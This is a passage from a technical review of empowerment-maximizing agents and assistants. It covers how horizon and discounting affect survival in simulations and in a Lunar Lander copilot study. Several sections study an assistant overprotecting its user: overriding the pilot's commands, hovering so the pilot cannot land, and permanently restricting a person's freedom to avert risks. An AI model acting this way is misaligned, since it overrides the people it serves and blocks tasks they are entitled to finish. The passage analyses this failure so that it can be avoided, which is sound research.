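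This average is safe only when the assistant can't affect who survives. It might help an assistant choose between two equally safe ways to arrange a kitchen, but wherever deaths are possible, it would need a separate rule against causing or allowing them.

### Capping the credit for survival

Another way to curb protection is to limit how much the assistant can gain by preventing a death. Normally a death removes all of the person's later scores, which at a daily discount of 0.9999 are worth 10,000 days of scores. The designer could instead set a fixed penalty of, say, 100 days' worth of scores. After a simulated death, the program would keep counting the scores the person would have had if they had lived, and subtract the penalty once.

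With this cap, the assistant still gives weight to the person's freedom in the distant future, but deaths count only a hundredth as much. The table compares the cap with the other settings. The last column shows the case where someone will certainly die tomorrow unless the assistant permanently restricts them.

| Setting | Treatment for a danger on day 90 | Treatment for a danger on day 365 | Bits given up for good to remove a daily hazard of 1 in 10,000 | Bits given up for good to prevent certain death tomorrow |
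|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | Refuses | Refuses | 1.0% | 99% |
| γ = 0.993 | Accepts | Refuses | 1.4% | 99% |
| γ = 0.9999 | Accepts | Accepts | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| γ = 0.9999, living futures only | Refuses | Refuses | None | No defined score |
| γ = 0.9999, each death costs 100 days | Accepts | Accepts | 0.5% | 1% |

The cap does better than a short horizon on the treatment and on small hazards. With the cap, the assistant would accept a month of reduced options to avoid a large risk a year away, and it would hardly restrict anyone over a daily risk of 1 in 10,000. But the cap fails badly in an emergency, because the assistant would let someone die if the only way to save them permanently removed 2% of their bits.

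Raising the cap brings back the original problem. With the cap at 5,000 days per death, the assistant would give up half of the person's bits to save them from certain death, but it would also give up 25% of them to remove the small daily hazard. Both figures rise in proportion to the cap.

The designer could apply the cap only to small risks and give full weight to risks above, say, 10%. The assistant would then accept the treatment, act in emergencies and mostly ignore the small hazard. However, a 9% risk would count for far less than an 11% risk, and the designer would have to decide what counts as one risk. A daily hazard of 1 in 10,000 is far below the threshold, but it adds up to a 31% chance of death over ten years.

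## Simulations of agents that maximize their own empowerment and can die

Simulations of agents that maximize their own empowerment test the link between horizon and survival most directly. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that agents with higher empowerment should, on average, be more likely to avoid death. In experiments, this mostly holds when the agent looks far enough ahead to detect a danger. Looking further ahead than that brings smaller gains, and in one study it left some agents with no reason to stay alive.

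Before each move, most of these agents predict which state each possible action would lead to, compute the n-step empowerment of those states and take the action with the highest score. They do not add up scores over time, so the experiments test the look-ahead but not the outer sum, which usually had the larger effect in the calculations.

### Staying upright

Jung and colleagues simulated a bicycle moving at constant speed, with a rider who can shift their weight or turn the handlebar. The bicycle counts as fallen once it tilts more than 12 degrees. A fallen bicycle has zero empowerment, and the program has no other reward for staying up.

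Looking three actions ahead, the agent kept the bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions. In many of the cases where the bicycle fell, no rider could have prevented it. One fall happened because the program estimated empowerment too inaccurately. The bicycle started upright but was tipping at 20 degrees per second, and the agent kept it from falling only when the program used more random samples for the estimate.

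The same look-ahead was enough to swing up a pendulum and balance it, although the motor was too weak to lift it directly. A five-action look-ahead was enough to swing up and balance an acrobot, a two-part robot that swings like a gymnast on a bar, but one of the available actions was a ready-made balancing routine. Neither machine can die, so these results show that maximizing empowerment leads to controllable positions, but not that it leads to survival.

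Jung and colleagues looked informally for the shortest horizon that worked for each system, partly because the number of action sequences grows quickly with the horizon. Their results therefore suggest a minimum useful horizon but do not show whether survival would improve, level off or fall at longer horizons.

They attribute the success of short horizons to smooth physics. A bicycle that leans a little is slightly harder to control than an upright one, so the score starts to drop well before a fall. But a pit just beyond the look-ahead does not lower the score.

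### Escaping lava

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) tested agents in a block world inspired by the game *Minecraft*. The agent can walk, climb one block at a time, and pick up, place or destroy blocks. To score a state, the program tries 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and takes the logarithm of the number of different places the agent ends up. An agent next to lava dies and can no longer move, so it scores zero.

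In one scenario, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of the world. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed, and it never touched the lava. The bridge raised the agent's empowerment score by giving it more places to go, so staying safe did not conflict with gaining freedom in this case.

In another scenario, lava spread from the far corner, advancing every fifth turn. At first the agent mostly ignored the lava, moving to the middle of the world and digging or stacking blocks. In the runs Salge and colleagues plotted, the scores began to drop around turn 10, as the lava cut off more of the sampled paths. The agent then usually built an island, dug a cave and sealed the entrance, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials.

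Salge and colleagues used a 15-step horizon throughout, so the trials do not show how survival depends on the horizon. Random sampling also shortens the look-ahead in practice, because the samples will probably miss a distant place that only a few exact sequences of actions can reach. Losing access to that place then hardly changes the empowerment estimate. The agent could react late and still survive because an island takes only a few turns to build. It would have done worse against a danger that needs early preparation, such as an illness that only a month-long treatment can cure.

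The most common solution was the island, sometimes just a single block on which the agent stood and did nothing. Agents in caves ended up with more room to move, but an agent that compares only the states one action away can easily miss this solution because it first makes the agent's situation worse.

### Looking past the planned moves

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv varied the horizon in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*. In their simulation, a player moves through a maze based on *Pac-Man* while three ghosts chase it by the shortest routes. A caught player can no longer move. The game has no points to collect, and the player has no instruction to survive.

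The look-ahead has two parts. The player chooses a sequence of n moves, and the program also considers what the player could do in the m moves after that. The experiments covered n from 1 to 4 and m from 0 to 4, with 100 games for each combination at each of three starting positions.

When m was zero, a longer n did not help the player survive, because the player chose sequences for how much they added to the range of reachable outcomes, and being caught counted like any other outcome. Survival improved when m was raised to 1 and with each additional step. At one starting position, the player needed a combined look-ahead of three or four moves to survive for long. The benefit of increasing m levelled off when n was large.

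Looking four steps ahead can thus be more useful when those steps follow a decision than when they end with it. The bicycle and lava agents always had some of this look-ahead, because they scored the states their next action would lead to.

The player also made a habit of letting a ghost come right up behind it, where the ghost's predictability gives the player more control over what happens next. Anthony and colleagues point out that the player also keeps the option of dying whenever it chooses. This fits the calculation that a death the agent can avoid adds to its potential empowerment. The player did not wait for a ghost when others were nearby and might surround it.

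### When every option ends in death

In *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*, Guckelsberger and Polani (2014) found that long horizons can be harmful. In their simulation, three agents share a food store that holds at most 12 units. Each agent is satisfied, in need or dead, and in each round it either eats two units or does nothing. An agent that does not eat goes from satisfied to in need, or from in need to dead, so it must eat at least every second round to survive.

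An agent in need scores zero, like a dead one, if fewer than two units are left, since it will die whatever it does.

Guckelsberger and Polani computed scores for look-aheads of one to ten rounds. They gave the agents one of two initial assumptions about the others. "Greedy" agents eat in every round, while "parsimonious" agents eat or wait with equal probability. During a run, each agent slowly corrects its assumption to match what it observes. The table shows the highest score of any state at the start of a run.

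| Food supply, as a share of what three greedy agents would eat | Look-ahead | Others assumed greedy | Others assumed parsimonious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 rounds | 3.00 bits | 1.95 bits |
| 100% | 6 rounds | 3.46 bits | 1.73 bits |
| 75% | 4 rounds | 3.32 bits | 2.14 bits |
| 75% | 6 rounds | 3.00 bits | 2.10 bits |
| 25% | 4 rounds | 1.00 bit | 1.81 bits |
| 25% | 6 rounds | 0 bits | 0.64 bits |

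With a full supply, agents that assumed greedy peers and looked more than one round ahead ate whenever they could. They preferred a low store, because a nearly full store has fewer levels left to reach. Guckelsberger and Polani call this strategy risk-seeking, since an agent that slightly underestimates the others' appetite may find nothing left to eat. At 75% of the full supply, agents with the same assumption preferred a high store, the risk-averse strategy.

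Agents that assumed parsimonious peers followed a mixed strategy at 75%, eating when the store was high and saving food when it was low. Up to this point, a longer look-ahead made them more careful, and they started to save while the store was still high.

At 25%, an agent that assumed greedy peers and looked six rounds ahead predicted that it would starve within that time whatever it did, so no state scored above zero. Since living and dying had the same score, the agent chose between them at random and could starve next to a store that still held food. Guckelsberger and Polani describe such agents as "helpless over the long term" and sometimes suicidal. The same thing happened with a one-round look-ahead if the store held fewer than seven units, because the agent expected the others to leave too little for its next meal.

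The prediction was also too pessimistic. The 12 units at the start were enough for six meals, and one agent needs only four to live through the eight rounds, so a survivor would have had enough if the others died.

Agents that assumed their peers were parsimonious were less likely to give up. They could not be sure how much the others would eat, so some chance of a later meal remained. The agents' scores shrank towards zero as the look-ahead grew, but living states still scored slightly higher than death, and this difference was enough to determine what the agents chose.

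Guckelsberger and Polani then ran 21,600 simulations with look-aheads of up to eight rounds. After eight rounds, survival was similar under both assumptions. After four rounds, survival under severe scarcity was much higher if agents assumed the others were parsimonious. At 25% of the full supply, all three agents were still alive after four rounds with a look-ahead of one round, so a longer look-ahead could not have improved survival. Guckelsberger and Polani suggest matching the look-ahead to the longest time an agent could survive.

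In this failure, the living states score the same as death. This differs from saturation in a maze at long horizons, where all living states tie with each other at a high score and death still scores clearly lower.

### Cell collectives that hold a shape

In *Selection for short-term empowerment accelerates the evolution of homeostatic neural cellular automata*, Grasso and Bongard (2023) also found an advantage for short look-aheads, but they did not measure an agent's survival. They simulated a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. Every living cell runs the same small neural network, which takes signals from the cell and its four neighbours as input and determines what signal the cell sends and whether it spreads. Starting from one cell, the collective has to grow into a 12-by-12 square within 50 steps and hold that shape.

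An evolutionary search selected networks for the accuracy of the shape. In some runs, it also selected for the mutual information between the signals cells sent and the signals they sensed k steps later. This quantity measures effective empowerment because it uses the signals that cells actually sent. Grasso and Bongard tried eight values of k from 1 to 45, with 35 runs for each.

The error in the shape was smallest at k = 1 and rose gradually with k. When the best collectives ran for another 50 steps, those evolved with k = 1 lost their shape more slowly than those evolved with k = 45.

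Part of the reason is that longer look-aheads had less data. In a run of 50 steps, k = 1 provides 49 time steps to compare, while k = 45 provides only five. When Grasso and Bongard repeated the k = 1 runs using only the last five, the advantage shrank but did not disappear. They also found that evolution made less progress in raising the 45-step score, perhaps because cells respond only to the previous step and have difficulty coordinating over longer periods.

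Selecting for cells that each sent a steady signal worked even better than selecting for short-term empowerment, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from influence itself. The experiment is also only loosely related to death, because cells outside the square are supposed to be dead and the search rewarded a stable shape directly.

### Recent simulations of agents that can starve

In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), an agent with limited energy and a five-step look-ahead moved back and forth between the middle of a room and its food. The empowerment agent in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) also looked five steps ahead. It explored only its surroundings because a second food source was too far away to affect its score. A ten-step look-ahead would have included that source, but the study did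 not use one because of the extra computation.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) does vary the horizon, for agents that collect ordinary payoffs and must keep a budget above zero to survive. In one example, the agent chose a risky action when it planned for 100 steps but not when it planned for 200. A safer action keeps the agent alive to collect later payoffs, which are worth more in total when more steps remain. The outer sum in the calculations has the same effect, although these agents do not maximize empowerment.

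*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) questions how designers model death for agents that seek varied actions and states. They usually model it as a state with no variety. But a real body becomes more disordered as it breaks down, so a more realistic model could make death attractive to these agents. Empowerment avoids this problem because it counts only variety that the agent controls.

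### From protecting oneself to protecting someone else

The helplessness that Guckelsberger and Polani found could also affect an assistant. Suppose a patient is certain to die within ten days, and a treatment could give them another week. An assistant with a fixed look-ahead of 30 days would score the patient at zero with or without the treatment. Adding up later scores would not help, because each also looks 30 days ahead. The assistant would have no reason to prolong the patient's life or to help with anything else in the meantime. A look-ahead of random length avoids this because it sometimes ends while the patient is still alive.

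The agents' success at avoiding death is harder to transfer to an assistant that protects a person. An agent that maximizes its own empowerment also chooses which of its options to use, so it can let a ghost come close and still step away in time. A person may not have noticed the ghost, and potential empowerment does not account for this, as in the example of the toddler beside the swimming pool.

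We also can't learn much from these experiments about how much freedom an assistant would take away. The agent on the one-block island gave up its own freedom, and no agent could gain by confining another. In the block world, the agent had perfect control over its movements and knew exactly what each action would do. Removing an option could not have raised its exact score, just as a railing can't raise the score of an agent that never slips, so there was no protective pressure to measure.

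The bridge and the dam are more encouraging because they made the agent safer by changing its surroundings. An assistant could do the same for a person, for example by repairing a broken stair, but only if it can make repairs as well as lock the door.

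## A study with human pilots in a landing game

In *AvE*, Du and colleagues tested an empowerment-based assistant with people playing a video game where a crash ends the episode. To their knowledge, this was the first successful use of the idea behind empowerment to assist human users.

The first experiment was a simulated task that involved no danger. A simulated person tries to reach a goal on a grid, but heavy blocks stand in the way. Only the assistant can move the blocks, and it is not told the goal. The person always reached the goal when the assistant maximized their empowerment, taking an average of 5.2 steps from a corner and 4.8 from the centre. An assistant that inferred the goal from the person's movements was faster when it had only two candidates, one of them correct, averaging 4.4 steps from a corner and 2.6 from the centre. When any cell could be the goal, it succeeded in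 90% of trials from a corner but only 50% from the centre. In the failed trials, it put a block on the goal, and the person waited beside the block without giving any further clue.

### The copilot and its bonus

In the game *Lunar Lander*, a player steers a small spacecraft with a main engine and two side thrusters, and tries to land it between two flags. The player gains points for landing there and loses points for crashing, leaving the screen or running out of time. The copilot can replace the player's commands. Its input doesn't include the flags' location, but it does include the player's last 20 commands, which give some indication of where the player wants to go.

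The basic design comes from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018). The copilot estimates how much future reward each of the six possible commands would bring. It discards those that fall too far below the best one, then picks whichever of the rest is closest to the pilot's command. A setting called pilot tolerance controls how far below the best a command can fall before it is discarded. At 0, the copilot always uses the command with the highest estimate, and at 1 it never overrides the pilot. Reddy and colleagues used 0.6 with human pilots. Flights in that study lasted at most 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds.

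Du and colleagues trained one copilot on the game's reward alone and another on

game reward + c · empowerment

where c is the bonus weight. For the empowerment term, they used the variance of the lander's final positions in ten random simulated futures from each state. They expected this bonus to favour stable flight, which is easier for a player to control. They tried weights from 0.00001 to 10, and 0.001 gave the best landing rates.

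Unlike the look-ahead and the outer discount, the bonus weight c multiplies all empowerment scores by the same number, so the survival weight is the same at any c above zero. An assistant with no other reward would behave the same with c at 0.001 as with c at 10. Here the copilot is also rewarded for landing, and c determines how much the person's empowerment counts relative to that reward.

### Landing rates with simulated pilots

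Du and colleagues first tested the copilots with simulated pilots. They trained a good pilot that knew where the flags were, then handicapped it in several ways. The table shows how often each pilot landed successfully.

| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last command 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
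| Gives a wrong command 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main engine | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The good pilot landed 58.2% of the time without help. The bonus helped most with the pilot that gave wrong commands, which did slightly worse with the ordinary copilot than alone. It made almost no difference to the slow pilot. These figures are for the best copilot Du and colleagues found for each pilot, so a copilot chosen in advance would probably do worse.

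### Twenty human pilots

The main study had 20 participants aged 21 to 49. Each practised for 25 flights and then flew 50 with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Du and colleagues varied the order of the copilots so that practice would not always favour the same one. Both copilots had already trained for 500 flights with the slow simulated pilot, and they continued to learn as the participants played.

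Participants landed successfully on 17% of flights with the copilot that lacked the bonus and 33% with the one that had it. The standard deviations between participants were 9 and 7 percentage points, respectively. If the bonus had no effect, a difference this large would appear in fewer than 1 in 10,000 studies.

Participants also rated their agreement with seven statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Because one of seven comparisons can easily look significant by chance, Du and colleagues also report p-values with a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons.

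| Statement | With bonus | Without bonus | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control over the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful controls | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| The copilot gave too much assistance | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| The copilot gave too little assistance | 3 | 3.45 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| The copilot improved over time | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.096 | 0.672 |
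| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| The copilot improved my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

Only the answer about making the task easier remains significant after the correction. The answers on control and overriding tend to favour the bonus, but they are weak evidence that it left people freer. Even with the bonus, the average answer on overriding was slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to agree that the copilot often overrode useful commands.

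Participants' comments suggest that the copilot with the bonus kept the lander steadier and slower but gave them less control over the side thrusters. Most could work with this because a slow lander gave them more time to steer towards the flags. The copilot without the bonus sometimes took over and flew away from the goal, or let the lander build up so much speed that it crashed. At this weight, then, losing some control over individual commands helped people do what they wanted.

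### When the copilot will not land

The same tendency became harmful when the weight, c, was larger. Du and colleagues report that raising c made the copilot concentrate more on stability, and that when c was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and only hover. They warn that an assistant that mainly maximizes empowerment can prevent landing altogether. Hovering keeps the lander from crashing but also keeps the pilot from finishing the task, which makes this the clearest observed case of an empowerment objective protecting someone in a way that defeats their goal.

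Du and colleagues describe this failure but don't measure it. They don't report how many flights hovered or the weight at which hovering begins. The landing rates and survey answers with human pilots all come from c = 0.001, where the copilot was helpful. One reviewer of the paper asked for a more thorough account of how the weight affects behaviour, since a bad choice could worsen the pilot's performance.

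A simple calculation shows why hovering can pay. A perfect landing ends the game just as a crash does, so both cost the copilot all later bonuses. Suppose that landing now would bring R points, and that each further step in the air brings a bonus of B points. Putting off the landing by one step pays if

B + γR > R, or B > (1 − γ)R

If a landing is worth 100 points, hovering earns a higher return than landing once the bonus per step exceeds 10 points at γ = 0.9, 1 point at 0.99 or 0.1 points at 0.999. Raising the outer discount from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore affects this choice as much as multiplying the bonus weight by ten. The calculation assumes that the lander can hover safely and that using fuel carries no penalty.

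It also leaves out the time limit, which may do little to discourage hovering. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 1,000 steps away is discounted to less than a twenty-thousandth of its original size. A copilot with a clock could collect bonuses until the last few seconds and then land, but Du and colleagues do not list a clock among their copilot's inputs.

If the bonus makes crashes worse for the copilot, it therefore also makes landings less attractive. If the later bonuses are worth 30 points in total, the copilot loses 30 points more from a crash and gains 30 points less from a landing than it would without the bonus. A designer could avoid this by continuing to give a bonus after a successful landing, but the program would then have to distinguish a good ending from a bad one, which empowerment does not do.

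The variance measure may add to the problem. Another reviewer pointed out that simulated futures from a state near the goal often end at the goal, so their final positions vary little and the bonus shrinks as the lander comes down. The reviewer also asked what a wheelchair with this bonus would do at a busy road, where crossing through traffic has more possible outcomes than using a pedestrian crossing.

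### How often other copilots block a landing

Three related studies put the hovering in context because their copilots had no empowerment bonus. Reddy and colleagues used a reward whose general part penalizes speed and tilt. Their 12 participants crashed less and landed more often with the copilot, but found that it stabilized the lander too aggressively, at the expense of its descent. In their simulations, the copilot cut the slow pilot's crash rate from 75% to 19% but raised its success rate only from 15% to 29%. About half of the assisted flights were therefore neither successes nor crashes, compared with a tenth of the unassisted flights. Some of these flights may have ended on the ground outside the flags.

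McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, counted each type of ending separately for eight human pilots. One copilot adjusted every command the pilot gave towards what an expert might do. The other stepped in only when its command was better than the pilot's for every possible landing site.

| Control | Landed at the goal | Landed elsewhere | Crashed or left the screen | Ran out of time |
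|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 14.0% | 0.2% | 85.8% | 0.0% |
| Copilot always active | 68.2% | 14.4% | 3.6% | 13.8% |
| Copilot steps in selectively | 91.7% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 0.1% |

The always-active copilot prevented nearly all crashes, but it kept pilots in the air until time ran out on about one flight in seven. The selective copilot almost eliminated these time-outs. Its crash rate was higher, although with only eight pilots the difference could be due to chance. Pilots also felt that their commands had more effect with the selective copilot. These results suggest that a designer can reduce overprotection by limiting when an assistant may intervene, without shortening its horizon.

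The assistant does not always cause a time-out. *To the Noise and Back* (2023) sorts simulated flights into successes, crashes and "floats", in which the lander stays up or otherwise fails to finish in time. Without help, one simulated pilot that sometimes gave random commands landed on 21% of its flights and crashed or left the screen on 28%, so about half were floats. With a copilot, floats fell to about a quarter of flights. An experimenter therefore needs to know how often a pilot hovers alone before attributing its hovering to the copilot.

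### What the study cannot settle

Du and colleagues varied the bonus weight but not the look-ahead or the outer discount, so their results are not direct evidence of how either affects protection. In describing the lander experiment, they also don't give the length of the simulated futures or the value of γ. Without those numbers, readers can't calculate whether the survival weight for a given hazard was 2% or 90%.

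The landing rate also does not show how much of the improvement came from preventing crashes. The rate could double because fewer pilots crashed, because more pilots steered to the right place, or both. Even a count of crashes would not isolate the effect of empowerment on survival, because the game's own reward already penalized crashes for both copilots.

The pilot and copilot also steered the same lander, but the simulated futures apply random commands directly to it, so the score is the same whichever of them is in charge. A copilot that overrode every command would leave the pilot with zero empowerment under the exact definition, but the bonus would not reflect this loss. The hovering that Du and colleagues saw may therefore be worse than exact empowerment would produce. An assistant that maximized the pilot's exact empowerment would still have a reason to postpone landing, but it would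 do better to let the pilot fly freely from side to side in the meantime.

### An experiment that would isolate the horizon

A better test would vary the look-ahead, the outer discount and the bonus weight independently while keeping the pilot tolerance fixed. At 50 steps per second, look-aheads of 10, 50 and 250 steps would cover 0.2, 1 and 5 seconds. Testing every combination of these with three discounts and three bonus weights would require 27 copilots, plus one with no bonus.

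The experimenter would have to rescale the bonus for each look-ahead. If every random command gives the lander an independent push, the variance of its final position grows roughly as the cube of the number of steps. Doubling the look-ahead would then make the bonus about eight times larger, and an increase in hovering might come from the larger bonus rather than the longer look-ahead. Dividing each bonus by its average value in ordinary flight would remove most of this difference.

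If γ = 0.9 applied to the whole reward, a landing six seconds away would have almost no value, and the copilot would hardly learn to land. The program could instead fix the discount for the landing reward and vary a separate one for the bonus. A higher discount also increases the total bonus, so the weights should span a wide enough range to include copilots with different discounts but equal totals. For example, in steady flight, a discount of 0.9 with a weight of 0.01 gives about the same total bonus as a discount of 0.99 with a weight of 0.001.

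To measure the pilot's own influence, the program should include the copilot's overrides in its simulated futures and estimate how much information the pilot's commands carry about the lander's later position. It would also need to simulate many more than ten futures per state, or it would usually miss small risks of a crash.

The experimenter should record crashes, time-outs, landings outside the flags and successful landings separately, and compare them with the same pilot's unassisted flights. The experimenter should also count overrides, grouped by what the pilot was trying to do. Firing the main engine to stop a fatal plunge is useful protection, while firing it every time the pilot tries to descend is the hovering failure. Replaying each overridden command in the simulator would show whether the override prevented a crash or only blocked a safe descent.

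Testing each of the 28 copilots over 50 flights would take up to eight hours per person, so most of the testing would have to use simulated pilots. Human pilots could then fly with a few copilots that differ only in look-ahead or only in discount. If a longer look-ahead reduced crashes but increased time-outs and blocked descents by a similar amount, it would replace one kind of failure with another.
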